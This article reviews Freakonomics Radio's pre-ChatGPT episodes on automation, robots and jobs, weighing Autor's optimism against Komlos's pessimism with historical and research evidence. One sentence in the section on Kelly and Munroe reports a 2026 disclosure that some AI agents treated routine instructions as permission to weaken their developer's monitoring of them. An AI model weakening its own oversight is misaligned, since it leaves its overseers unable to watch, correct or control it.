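# Freakonomics Radio on robots, automation and driverless cars before ChatGPT

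## The programme, its automation episodes and the history it drew on

Freakonomics Radio is an American podcast and public-radio programme about economics and everyday behaviour, hosted by the journalist Stephen J. Dubner. It grew out of *Freakonomics*, the 2005 book Dubner wrote with the economist Steven Levitt. The University of Chicago, where Levitt made his career, credits the book with launching a "media empire" of a sequel, a film and a podcast. The podcast began in 2010 and also airs weekly on NPR stations, according to its network's description, reposted by VoiceRank. Levitt joins some episodes to answer listeners' questions, but Dubner conducts the interviews and narrates. Some of the boldest claims about machines and work come from his narration rather than from the economists.

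Between 2013 and 2021, ten episodes of Freakonomics Radio dealt wholly or partly with machines that replace workers or drivers. The period ends with the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, because it changed which machines people had in mind. The earlier episodes are about factory robots, cars that steer themselves and software that follows rules. In 2015 David Autor, a labour economist at MIT who appears in three of the ten, named writing a persuasive essay as something nobody knew how to program a computer to do, but ChatGPT could write one on request. The show's subject changed too, and in 2023 it ran an interview with Microsoft's chief executive about the "A.I. revolution" and a three-part series, "How to Think About A.I.", with Adam Davidson as guest host.

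A few terms from economics recur throughout. *Creative destruction* is Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for the way new industries and their jobs displace old ones. *Technological unemployment* is a lasting loss of work that occurs when machines take over jobs and too little new work is created to replace them. A machine is a *substitute* for workers when it does their tasks, and a *complement* when it makes their remaining work more productive. The same machine can be both. A front-end loader, one of Autor's examples, substitutes for labourers with shovels and complements its driver.

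### The episodes

The show reissues old episodes freely, sometimes with new figures and narration, so an episode's first release date does not always show when Dubner said a given sentence. Most of the dates come from Freakonomics Radio's archive pages: *Stephen Dubner* for December 2013, *John Komlos* for the 2015 episode and its replay, *Universal Basic Income* for the two interviews with the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and *James Rosenman* for the robot episode of 2021.

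The dates of the remaining episodes come from other outlets. *Freakonomics Radio* (2013), from the public-radio business programme Marketplace, featured Dubner's first ride in a driverless car, and Erripis (2013), in *Driverless Vehicles*, repeated the question from that broadcast. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) gives the date of the basic income episode. That episode's guests appear in the listing for *Is the World Ready for a Guaranteed Basic Income?*, a later update from Freakonomics Radio. The Auto Channel's *Ford CEO Jim Hackett on Freakonomics* (2018) announced the Ford interview on the day of its release.

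| First release and later versions | Episode | Guests | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2013 | "Baby, You Can Program My Car" | Raj Rajkumar, Carnegie Mellon University | Can the driverless car reduce the 34,000 traffic deaths a year in the US? |
| 5 December 2013 | "The Most Dangerous Machine" | Carol Jean Lambert and others | How dangerous are cars, if they kill over a million people a year and yet driving has never been safer? |
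| 29 January 2015; replay 22 March 2017 | "How Safe Is Your Job?" | David Autor; the economist John Komlos; the cartoonist Randall Munroe; Richard Lieberman and James Barron on pianos | Has creative destruction become too destructive? |
| 13 April 2016; update September 2025 | "Is the World Ready for a Guaranteed Basic Income?" | Erik Brynjolfsson, Evelyn Forget, Robert Gordon, Sam Altman, Greger Larson | What would protect financially vulnerable people if technology wiped out their jobs? |
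| 2016 | "The Future (Probably) Isn't as Scary as You Think" | Kevin Kelly, internet pioneer | How worried should we be about the future? |
| 2017 | "Did China Eat America's Jobs?" | David Autor | What did trade with China do to American workers? |
| April 2017 | "Is Income Inequality Inevitable?" (part 2 of "Earth 2.0") | Bryan Caplan, Jeffrey Sachs, Alice Rivlin, James Robinson, Erik Olin Wright and others | How can an economy need and value everybody when technology makes old jobs obsolete? |
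| 8 November 2018 | "Can an Industrial Giant Become a Tech Darling?" | Jim Hackett, chief executive of Ford | Can a century-old carmaker become the centre of a "transportation operating system"? |
| January 2019; update 18 December 2019 | "Why Is This Man Running for President?" | Andrew Yang | What should the country do for the many losers behind each economic winner? |
| 5 May 2021; update 18 November 2024 | "How to Stop Worrying and Love the Robot Apocalypse" | David Autor; Karen Eggleston and Yong Lee, economists; James Rosenman, head of a nursing home | Economists expect collaborative robots to reinvigorate work: should we believe them? |

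The guests were varied. Carol Jean Lambert Books' *In the Media* recounts that Lambert came on to admit a great-grandfather's part in America's first car wreck. Altman, who appeared in 2016 to discuss how to support people whose jobs technology might destroy, went on to run the company that released ChatGPT. The show's episode descriptions also differ in outlook. According to the description of the Kelly interview on Freakonomics Radio's *Harry Huggins* page, which collects one producer's episodes, "robots will probably take your job" but the future will still be great. The same page sums up Yang's theme as a "war on normal people". In the Ford description, Freakonomics Radio asks whether Hackett is "whistling past the graveyard" and leaves the question open.

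"Earth 2.0", a series about rebuilding the world's institutions from scratch, is a borderline case. The second part belongs with the automation episodes because it contains a long exchange on the subject, but the first part does not. Freakonomics Radio's *Max Roser* page dates the first part, "What Would Our Economy Look Like?", to 12 April 2017 and describes it as an introduction to economics in general. The second part followed a week later, and Freakonomics Radio's *James Robinson* page lists the future of work first among its subjects. The "robots" tag on Freakonomics Radio's website also covers a 2021 radio hour on the minimum wage, but the description there concerns poverty, job loss and a $15 federal wage and doesn't mention machines.

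### Pianos, farms and horses

"How Safe Is Your Job?" argues largely from history, starting with pianos. Lieberman, a historian, and Barron, a *New York Times* writer, had each written a book about Steinway. They told Freakonomics Radio how the piano lost its place at the centre of home entertainment. Barron puts the peak at 1905, when makers produced 400,000 pianos. In 1914 piano sales came to $56 million, more than double those of phonographs. By 1919 phonograph sales had reached $158 million, and by 1933 two-thirds of American homes had a radio. Steinway tried making gliders during the Second World War, and afterwards made caskets from wood that had lain too long in its yard. By 2013 the industry was down to 32,000 acoustic pianos, 8% of the peak.

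Dubner compared the piano's decline with the growth of the industries that took over. Citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he counted more than 200,000 Americans in radio and television broadcasting, another 300,000 in film and sound recording, and nearly 100,000 repairing electronic equipment, or some 600,000 jobs in all. But his figures for the piano industry count pianos rather than workers. The episode doesn't say how many people the piano factories employed in 1905, how many of them found work in the new trades, or how they fared in the meantime. Much of the film industry would also presumably exist whatever had happened to the piano. Dubner did allow that the replacements come "maybe with more jobs, but maybe with fewer jobs". The story does show that an industry can shrink to a small fraction of its former size while people spend their money and working lives on things its makers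 had never heard of.

Autor's farming comparison has firmer numbers. At the turn of the twentieth century, 40% of US employment was in farming. By 2015 the share was under 2%, and the country had far more food. Autor used farming as an example of a sector that becomes so productive that it needs fewer people, and medicine as an example of one where productivity and employment rose together. The fall in farming's share took more than a century, averaging about a third of a percentage point a year. At that speed, much of the adjustment can happen between generations, as farmers' children take other work.

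Autor's figures for the computer age suggest a quicker change than in farming. He recalled, off the top of his head, that production, clerical, administrative and sales jobs had fallen from about 55% of employment to about 45% in 20 years, or half a point a year. Both rates are rough averages, and farming surely had some faster decades. Still, they make it hard to cite farming as proof that economies have already coped with disruption as great as any computers could cause. Autor stressed in the same interview that pace matters a lot.

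Autor disputed the popular story that the car industry created more jobs than blacksmiths, stable boys and carriage drivers lost. He thought this "extremely unlikely to be true", because looking after horses takes so much labour. He argued that the car reduced net employment in personal transport, and that the new jobs came instead from road building, motels, the travel trade and fast food, which he said nobody had anticipated. He gave no employment figures, so his argument rests on reasonable estimates of orders of magnitude rather than measurement.

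Six years later, in the November 2024 version of *How to Stop Worrying and Love the Robot Apocalypse*, Freakonomics Radio told the popular story anyway. Dubner says that a carriage maker or stable hand who lost a job "could probably find work in an auto plant". Both men could be right, since Autor was counting all the jobs in a sector while Dubner was picturing one worker, and carmakers no doubt did hire some stable hands. But Dubner leaves out a difficulty that Autor's account raises. If the car industry employed fewer people than the horse economy had, many displaced workers had to wait for industries that were in their infancy or did not yet exist, and a motel opening twenty years later would have been little help to a groom who needed work immediately.

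Komlos, the pessimist of the 2015 episode, accepted that workers in earlier times had moved easily from dying trades to growing ones, but argued that this was no longer true. The programme therefore left this favourable account of the past largely unchallenged, and even Komlos disputed only the conclusion usually drawn from it.

The guests of "Earth 2.0" drew different lessons from the same history. Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, told Freakonomics Radio that humanity would still be in the Stone Age if it had met each new idea by asking whose job would go. He saw this history as a reason to let innovation run. Sachs, an economist at Columbia, described work moving from fields to factories and, as robots took over the factories, to services. But he also said that robotics and automation would "eat up a lot of jobs", and that without deliberate effort a lot of people would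 be left behind. He concluded that institutions change when technology does, and that people have to decide how.

### The Luddites

The Luddites are the one comparison on the show where a guest agreed with the fears of the people involved. Autor described them as artisanal weavers in nineteenth-century Britain who rioted over a powered loom because they expected it to let unskilled workers do skilled work, and so to cut their earnings. "And chances are they were right," he said. His claim was limited to people whom a machine replaces directly and cannot complement, and he made it as part of a broader argument that rising productivity generally raises wages.

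Autor's sketch simplifies who the Luddites were. The machine-breaking began in 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames and objected largely to employers using those frames, and untrained labour, to make cheap goods. It spread to the croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand and attacked the machines that did the same job, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power looms. Only the Lancashire attacks fit Autor's picture of weavers and looms, but the grievance he attributed to the Luddites fits more widely, since skilled workers in each district saw employers finding ways to do without their skill.

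Later research supports him on pay. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that real wages for cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton textiles became one of the largest sectors of the British economy. The power loom does not fully explain the early part of that record, because it was still rare in 1812, and war, disrupted trade and a surplus of weavers were already pushing earnings down. But a weaver who feared that year that machines would hold down pay for skilled work judged the prospects for the rest of his working life fairly well.

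Acemoglu and Johnson draw a general lesson that is mostly missing from the show's comparisons. According to the notes for *Is Technological Progress Good for Everyone?*, a Capitalisn't podcast interview with Acemoglu, the thesis of the pair's book *Power and Progress* is that the distribution of power in a society shapes who benefits from technical progress. If so, the eventual rise in British living standards did not follow automatically from the machines, and it does not show that the next machines will have the same effect. Johnson made the argument on Freakonomics Radio itself, though only after ChatGPT. In the interview with Davidson that MIT News quotes, he says that the result depends on whether the people who build and deploy a technology are trying to replace workers or to make them more productive and able to take on new tasks.

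### Aristotle, Rome and the claim that fear is overstated

The show draws on history most broadly in the robot episode. Dubner says that people have long feared technology would destroy our way of life, that Aristotle shared the worry, and that the Romans banned some technologies "because of the expected job loss". After clips from *Frankenstein*, *Terminator 2* and *The Matrix*, he concludes that, as history has repeatedly shown, "the fear of new technologies tends to be overstated" and that the gains make most people better off.

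This passage is quoted from the November 2024 update, and part of it was certainly written after the first broadcast. Dubner leads into Aristotle by remarking that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, is now the most valuable listed company in the world, and it wasn't in May 2021. The update also dates the report of an MIT task force that Autor co-chaired to December 2021, seven months after the episode that discussed it, while the source list below the transcript dates the report to 2020.

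The ancient examples of worry about machines taking work are weak. Writers on automation usually cite a passage in the *Politics* where Aristotle imagines shuttles that weave and plectrums that play the lyre by themselves. He says master craftsmen would then need no assistants and masters no slaves. But he is explaining why households keep slaves, and shows no sign of worrying that weavers would lose their livelihood.

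For Rome, the best-known evidence is an anecdote in Suetonius's life of the emperor Vespasian, written decades after Vespasian's death. An engineer offers to haul some heavy columns to the Capitol at small expense. Vespasian rewards him for the invention but declines to use it, saying that he must be allowed to feed the common people. This is the motive Dubner describes, but Vespasian only turns down one device for one job. In another story, a craftsman under Tiberius invented flexible glass, and the authorities are said to have destroyed his workshop. But Pliny the Elder, who reports the story, says they feared that metals would lose their value, and he doubts that it happened. Neither story shows that Rome outlawed technologies to save jobs, and the episode's source list includes no work on the ancient world.

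The generalisation conflates two claims, since most people may gain from a technology over the long run while the particular people who feared it lose, which is roughly what Autor had said of the Luddites. The film clips add to the confusion, because the fear that a machine will turn on humanity is different from the fear that it will do a clerk's job, and the failure of the first to come true is no evidence about the second. Dubner does immediately raise the possibility that this time is different, and cites a finding that one industrial robot can reduce employment by as many as six workers. Earlier in the same episode, he recalls that economists had predicted American manufacturing workers would move into better jobs when theirs went to China. Many never did, so in that case the experts had worried too little.

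## The case that machines create new work and help workers

In the 2015 episode "How Safe Is Your Job?", Autor made the show's fullest case that work would not run out. He said people are alarmed because they reason that when a firm buys a computer to do calculations, one fewer person has a job as a calculator. He called that reasoning "in general incorrect", though not always, and gave three reasons.

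### Higher output, lower prices, new industries

Autor's first reason is that a machine makes the remaining workers more productive, which generally raises their earnings. This concerns pay more than the number of jobs. If one driver with a loader moves as much earth as twenty people with shovels, the driver may well earn more than any of them did, but the other nineteen still need work. The other two reasons have to explain where that work comes from.

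Higher productivity also lowers prices, so people buy more. Autor's example was air travel: people wouldn't travel so far if flying weren't so cheap. Whether the extra sales save jobs depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 workers, output per worker doubles and the price halves. If the elasticity of demand is *e*, sales grow by a factor of 2^*e*. Each unit now takes half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow 1.41 times and employment falls to about 707 workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow 2.83 times and employment rises to about 1,414. At exactly 1, employment stays the same. This assumes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If they keep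 some of it as profit, the price falls less and the industry needs fewer workers than these figures in every case.

Farming, Autor's example of a sector that shrank as it improved, fits the price explanation, because people eat only so much more when food gets cheap. Medicine, his example of growth, fits less well, since American medical care has not become cheap. Demand for it grew largely because doctors could do more for their patients.

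Autor's third reason covers industries like farming. When people spend less on food and have more free time, they use the extra money and time for other things. He said tourism, video games and fine cooking grew this way. This reason is the hardest of the three to check in advance, because nobody can list the industries that don't exist yet. Autor told Dubner that he sometimes imagines living when electric motors replaced steam engines. He could easily have convinced himself then that jobs were about to run out, because he would never have foreseen how large medicine, software or tourism would become. The economist John Maynard Keynes had expected a 15-hour working week, but people found other things to want, and Autor said he didn't think "we're about to run out of ideas this time."

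But new things to buy create jobs only if making them takes people. The industries on Autor's list did need people, and he later helped to measure how much new work had appeared. Freakonomics Radio's *What Do People Do All Day?*, a 2024 episode with Autor among its guests, opens with the statistic that 60% of the jobs Americans do today didn't exist in 1940. The episode's resource list includes *New Frontiers*, a 2024 paper by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller that traces new job titles through census records from 1940 to 2018. A new title can be a narrower version of an old trade, so the 60% is not all new kinds of work. Before 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. *New Frontiers* also finds that automation reduced demand for labour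 more in the last four decades of the period than before, while inventions that complement workers did not increase it more than before.

### Routine tasks and the persuasive essay

Dubner himself objected in 2015 that median wages in the US had stagnated despite all this productivity. Autor granted that not everyone wins, and he explained who loses in terms of what computers can do.

A conventional computer follows explicit instructions, so it can do only tasks for which someone can write the instructions. Autor and his colleagues call these tasks routine, "in the sense of being codifiable". Computers took on encryption, banking and census-taking first, then word processing and clerical work. Cleaning hotel rooms is dull, but it isn't routine in this sense, because every room is messy in a different way and no one has written a program that covers them all.

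Autor explained the drop in the share of factory, office and sales jobs, from about 55% to about 45%, by saying that much routine work sat in the middle of the pay scale. He said the share was not heading for zero, because most jobs mix routine tasks with others. Secretaries still existed, and did much more complex work than they had 30 years earlier. Jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale: professional, technical and managerial jobs at the top, and food service, cleaning, security, driving and personal care at the bottom. Autor called the tasks at the bottom "extremely difficult to automate", but a few sentences later Dubner described the same jobs as "increasingly susceptible to automation", and the contradiction is not resolved in the episode.

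Autor gave three examples of work that computers could not do: writing a persuasive essay, coming up with a great new hypothesis and developing an exciting product. "We don't have a cookbook for doing that," he said. That is still true, but the developers of language models found that they didn't need one. They train a model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The model learns from examples what nobody could write down as rules. Models trained this way can now write essays and propose hypotheses.

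Autor has since revised his account of which work machines can do. His lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (Autor 2026), separate AI from traditional computing using a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge that goes back to the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Explicit knowledge consists of fully specified rules, whereas people acquire tacit knowledge through practice and often can't put it into words. In an essay quoted by Societas, Autor argues that the need for explicit rules long kept traditional computers out of much high-paid work, because managers and professionals use judgement on one-off cases. AI systems can learn some of that judgement. His old theory therefore still explains why office computing reduced mid-level employment, but it's no longer a reason to think that the top jobs he described in 2015 as growing are safe from automation.

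Dubner had one of those jobs, and he asked Autor how likely a robot was to replace him. Autor put the odds at "extremely slim". Jasmine, a synthetic voice from the speech company Cepstral, then read out the programme's credits. The forecast has held up, since Dubner still hosts the show. Autor thought that people who can communicate, tell a story and analyse would have a bright future, though he said podcasting was not safe "per se". That reasoning has held up less well, because language models can now do all three to some degree. Dubner may still have his job simply because listeners want to hear him.

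By the time of the robot episode, first released in 2021, Autor had already seen automation reach skilled work. An insurance company he described to Freakonomics Radio illustrates his first mechanism in full. It had whole floors of what he called forensic accountants, who searched claims for fraud and overpayment. Software had taken over much of the searching. The remaining work was more interesting, with "less tedium and more action", but the company needed fewer people to do it. It cut their number mostly by slowing its hiring, so the loss fell largely on people who would otherwise have got those jobs.

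### What Autor says now

Autor still makes the three-part argument. In a *Wall Street Journal* panel of June 2026, excerpted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, he said that technology automates, complements and creates new expertise. But he now rules out less than he once did. In 2015 he treated the end of work as something he could imagine being wrong about. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), an essay he wrote with Neil Thompson of MIT, maintains that AI will reshape the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, but the scenarios it considers extend to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

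The emphasis on expertise also qualifies his old claim that machines raise the earnings of the workers who remain. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both jobs prevent collisions, but far fewer people can do the second. Expertise commands a price when it is scarce and serves a goal that people will pay for. On this account, the effect of automation on pay depends on which part of a job is automated. Automating the easy part leaves harder work, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. Automating the hard part lets more people do the job, so pay falls, even if employment grows. Autor and Thompson complain that economists habitually equate a job's exposure to AI with its loss.

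Autor is less settled on what human experts can still offer that AI can't. Goforth, in *Does AI Replace the Expert?*, quotes a 2025 article in *The Atlantic* by Autor and James Manyika, a Google executive, that lists what people often bring and "today's AI models cannot". The list includes tacit knowledge, situational context, ethical intuition and emotional intelligence, but Autor says elsewhere that AI can learn tacit knowledge. The two claims may be compatible, because a model can learn judgement that shows up in millions of recorded examples but is less likely to learn what a nurse knows about one particular ward. If so, the nurse's advantage lasts only until someone records what happens on the ward.

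It is also unclear whom the new tools help. On a podcast (Thoman, *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*), Autor hoped that better tools would let more people do expert work, restoring some of the mid-level jobs that computers had eliminated. By October 2026, he was calling AI a "skill-disequalizer", a term that suggests wider gaps in skill, and warning young professionals about "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). In a January 2026 interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), he estimated that at least half of workers already use AI in their jobs, some without their employer's knowledge. In April, according to The Singju Post (2026), he and Acemoglu discussed wage insurance and property rights in data as ways to spread the gains, measures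 that would be unnecessary if the gains spread on their own.

### Kelly and Munroe

Kevin Kelly, who co-founded *Wired* magazine, reached a conclusion similar to Autor's in 2015 but conceded more. Freakonomics' *Kevin Kelly* page says that in his 2016 episode he expected both widespread job losses to robots and a good future. He explained how both could happen on the economics podcast EconTalk the same year. People's job, in the words that Afflictor's *Our Jobs Into The Future Will Be To Invent Jobs* took as a headline, will be to invent jobs that they can automate and give to the robots. People do a task while it is new and poorly understood, then hand it over once they have worked out how to do it. Afflictor's writer accepted this for the long run but worried about the years in between. A second worry now is that a machine able to learn from examples may pick up the new job almost as soon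 as people have invented it.

Asked on EconTalk why he was so optimistic, Kelly answered, "Because I read a lot of history", and added that new technology would bring a host of new problems, according to the transcript on MacroVoices. He has since said much the same about AI. According to the Freakonomics description of a later interview, "Will A.I. Make Us Smarter?", he believes AI will create more problems for humanity and help to solve them. In autumn 2026 he returned in an episode called "What's Our Job as Humans Anymore?", a title close to his 2013 remark, which Afflictor also quotes, that we are "constantly redefining what humans are here for".

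In 2015 the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who had built robots in a NASA lab, addressed a different fear, that machines would take control. He expected robots in 50 years to be beyond anything we'd imagine, but he doubted they would take over, because people would never agree to it. He told Freakonomics Radio that passengers might accept a plane that flies itself, but not one that decides where they are going. They buy a ticket from an organisation they trust, and people in that organisation control the plane. But in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. Though far from a takeover, this shows that people can lose some control without agreeing to it.

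### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Unlike the 2015 episode, the robot episode included a study of what happened to workers when machines arrived. The study looked at cobots, robots built to work safely beside people, which must detect anyone nearby in a way that ordinary industrial robots do not. Karen Eggleston, a Stanford economist, described to Freakonomics Radio the kinds that Japanese nursing homes use. Some monitor residents at night in case they roll out of bed or trip. Others lift people with big arms, strap onto carers to protect their backs, or help residents walk or bathe. Japan has the world's oldest population and a shrinking workforce, and it admits fewer foreign workers than many rich countries. Its government has subsidised such machines since 2015.

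Eggleston, Yong Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka gathered data on 860 nursing homes. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would have been misleading, because the adopters tended to be much larger and might have employed more people anyway. The researchers instead used differences in subsidies between prefectures, Japan's regional governments, some of which paid as much as 50% of a robot's cost. A home in a generous prefecture was more likely to buy a robot for a reason unrelated to how it was run, so the researchers could use the subsidies to estimate the robots' effects. The method fails if prefectures were generous because their homes were short of staff, which is plausible because governments often direct subsidies to places with a problem.

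Robot adoption led to more care workers, but the additional workers were "non-regular", on part-time or flexible contracts. Regular nurses earned modestly less. Dubner suggested to Eggleston that this meant more human workers at a lower wage, and she partly agreed. But the most common robots were monitoring robots, which shorten the long night shifts, and a nurse who earns a little less for fewer hours is not obviously worse off. A less favorable explanation, in the terms Autor and Thompson use now, is that a home can manage with more junior staff if a machine takes over some of the watching that needed an experienced nurse. Pay and headcount alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

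Dubner said that when he first read the paper, he imagined a headline about how workers had thought robots were their enemies, but now robots looked like their best friends. He asked whether that was too sunny. "Yeah, I think it is a little sunny," Eggleston replied, "although it is a little bit surprising." She hoped that the carers who stayed would have less back pain and more time for the people they looked after.

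A later paper by the same team gave that hope some support. Dubner reports in the episode's November 2024 update that cobots had not reduced the number of workers, that fewer employees left, and that patient outcomes improved. For staff, the lower turnover may be the most telling result, since people tend to stay in jobs that have become more bearable. The update also includes James Rosenman, who runs a nursing home north of New York City. In 2021 the home had little more than an iPad on wheels for remote doctors and a companion robot, and Rosenman complained that he couldn't get a bed in the US that turns patients. By 2024 he had a semi-robotic system that helps nursing assistants turn them. He credited the remote doctors with cutting hospital readmissions, though he gave no figures.

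Lee's example of a helpful robot came from a construction company that could no longer find people with 10 or 20 years' experience of digging foundations. It built a machine that let someone with perhaps one year's experience do the same work. Lee called this augmenting a less skilled worker, which is a fair description if the experts have all retired. But if some still want the work, the machine also lets employers replace them with less skilled workers, as the Luddites feared.

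### Robots in American factories

Before it gets to Japan, the episode cites a much bleaker estimate, that up to six jobs are lost for each industrial robot. The figure comes from *Robots and Jobs*, a paper by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020. They compared American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. Some zones had more of the industries that were adopting robots, especially car-making. To separate the effect of robots from other troubles of American industry, they predicted each zone's exposure from how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

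The episode's figure of six jobs lost per robot is about right for the area around the factory, but about twice too high for the country. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by about 0.39 percentage points compared with zones that had none. A thousand workers correspond to a population of roughly 1,650, and 0.39% of that is a little over six people. The count includes people who didn't work near the robot, such as shop staff whose customers had lost their wages. Cheaper goods from robot-using factories also help people in the rest of the country. After allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national loss at 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 workers per robot, and the fall in wages at 0.42%. The national figure is therefore still a net loss after counting the price effect on which Autor's argument partly rests.

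Robots may affect nursing homes differently from car plants for several reasons. A welding robot does a welder's whole task, while a bed sensor only alerts a carer who is needed. Japanese homes also had vacancies they couldn't fill, and minimum staffing rules limit how many carers they could have dismissed. The period studied may matter too. Acemoglu and Restrepo's data stop in 2007, and Lee told Freakonomics Radio that in a separate study of manufacturing, covering 11 years, robots at first replaced workers and later became more collaborative.

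The studies also differ in scope, since Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at everyone in an area, while the Japanese team looked at individual homes. A business that buys robots may grow by taking customers and staff from rivals that don't, so it can employ more people while employment across the industry falls. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found this pattern among French manufacturers. Because carers are scarce in Japan, some of the extra workers in the homes with robots may have come from the homes without them.

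## The case that this time too many workers would lose

In "How Safe Is Your Job?", John Komlos, a retired economist from the University of Munich, disagreed with Autor. He had argued in his paper "Has Creative Destruction Become More Destructive?" that it had. He accepted that steam engines, railways and telephones had been good for jobs on balance, but he thought the reasons no longer held.

### Kodak, Apple and the kerosene lamp

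Komlos told Freakonomics Radio that the electric bulb destroyed the kerosene lamp business, but that business was small and used little capital. The people who lost their jobs could easily find others, he said, because the new industries needed a lot of labour and only skills that newcomers could learn at work. He argued that digital firms now bring down large employers. Amazon had destroyed 1,200 Borders bookshops, he said, and the selfie had destroyed Kodak, which employed 145,000 people at its peak, mostly in middle-class jobs. The winners hire few people by his count, with 47,000 at Apple and 7,000 at Facebook.

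He cited figures for the whole economy to show that the losers hadn't found work elsewhere. The US had two and a half million fewer full-time workers than in 2007. The median household income was $5,000 lower, and after inflation it was below its 1998 level. He blamed globalisation and poor schooling for part of this.

The lamp is a convenient example. In farming and hand-loom weaving, earlier inventions had already destroyed far more work than Kodak ever provided.

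The company figures are weaker still. Kodak's 145,000 was a worldwide total from the 1980s, while the 47,000 given for Apple matches what the company reported for the US alone in 2012. Apple had about 93,000 employees worldwide by late 2014. Headcounts also leave out people at other firms who write apps or assemble phones, and those who worked at the photo shops that closed. Komlos predicted that Apple would not be a job creator in the foreseeable future, but by 2025 it employed over 160,000 people. Amazon grew from about 150,000 employees to more than 1.5 million, far more than Borders ever had, though a bookseller might not see a warehouse job as a replacement.

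His figures for the whole economy bear more directly on the question, but he compared a peak year with a slow recovery from the worst recession since the 1930s. Such a comparison can't distinguish a slump from technological unemployment, but later data can. Full-time employment passed its 2007 peak later in 2015. About 77% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job when the episode came out, and more than 80% did by early 2020 and again by 2023. Whatever computers were doing to particular trades, they were not leaving a growing share of Americans without work. Median household income rose 5% after inflation in 2015 alone and reached a record in 2019, according to the Census Bureau. Inflation then eroded it, and by 2024 it was back at about the 2019 level.

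Komlos had a better case on the quality of the jobs. Autor discussed the pessimism of the 2010s with the political scientist Yascha Mounk in March 2026, a date given in MIT's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal* (2026). He said the labour shortage since the pandemic had been "really dramatic and positive" for pay at the bottom, but that much of the job growth for people without degrees was in badly paid, insecure hourly service work.

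### Tomorrow or in fifty years

In 2015, Autor answered fears like Komlos's by arguing that the harm depends on how fast the change comes. He asked Dubner to imagine that Amazon began selling a "Bezosbot" for $1,000, with delivery in 48 hours. It would take the children to school, clean the house, cook and look after the garden. Buyers would be delighted, but millions of people who clean houses for a living would be ruined. If Amazon instead announced that the robot would go on sale in fifty years, the problem would be much smaller, because people would train for other work.

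Retirement explains why fifty years makes such a difference. If careers last 40 years and the workers in an occupation are spread evenly across all ages, one in 40 retires each year. The occupation can then shrink by 2.5% of its original size every year without dismissing anyone, as long as nobody new joins. If it shrinks faster than that, some people have to leave in mid-career.

But in Autor's example the technology arrives slowly and workers have fifty years' notice, and workers seldom get notice of real inventions. His list of tasks that computers couldn't do included writing persuasive essays, and a student who took it as career advice in 2015 had less than eight years before ChatGPT came out. Time to retrain also helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. Komlos doubted that there were, and on that point Autor had to rely on his other argument, that higher productivity creates new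 industries.

### What happened after the China shock

Some of the best evidence for the pessimists comes from Autor's own research. In a clip from the 2017 China episode that Freakonomics Radio replayed in the robot episode, he said that when American factories lost out to Chinese imports, some of their workers became unemployed, some went onto disability benefits and some left the labour market altogether. He called the move to new work "slow, frictional, and scarring". How workers fared depended on their education. Dubner suggested that a textile firm's personnel manager would find the same job elsewhere but the people on the line probably wouldn't, and Autor agreed.

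In a 2016 paper, Autor, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 2% of American employment. A change can therefore do lasting damage to the workers it affects while barely showing in the national figures that count against Komlos's argument.

*Places versus People*, a 2025 paper by Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and colleagues, follows the workers and the towns separately up to 2019. After 2010, the number of jobs in the affected places more than recovered. But the new jobs, largely in lower-paid services, went mostly to young people and immigrants starting their first American job. Former factory workers rarely moved into these jobs and never fully made up their lost earnings. This fits the pace argument well, because the towns took a generation to adapt, which was too long for workers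 who were already 45.

The same researchers had found that automation affected jobs differently from trade, though. In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment fell in areas exposed to Chinese imports between 1980 and 2007. In areas with a lot of routine work that computers could do, the mix of jobs changed but total employment did not fall. Computers spread through offices everywhere over decades, while imports hit a few industries, often in towns with little other industry. The industrial robots that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, which did reduce local employment, were similarly concentrated.

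Autor also thought the US had handled the consequences badly. He ranked it "at the bottom of the top dozen" rich countries in adapting to the future of work. He said low-paid Canadians earned 25% more an hour than low-paid Americans, though he doubted the Canadians were 25% more productive. His MIT task force was sure only that the US would go on producing badly paid jobs. He preferred too many of these jobs to too few, because a surplus makes employers compete for workers.

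### Basic income, from Dauphin to OpenAI

The 2016 episode "Is the World Ready for a Guaranteed Basic Income?" discussed how to help the workers who lose out. According to the description BIEN quotes, many full-time jobs don't pay a living wage, and even those "may be obliterated by new technologies".

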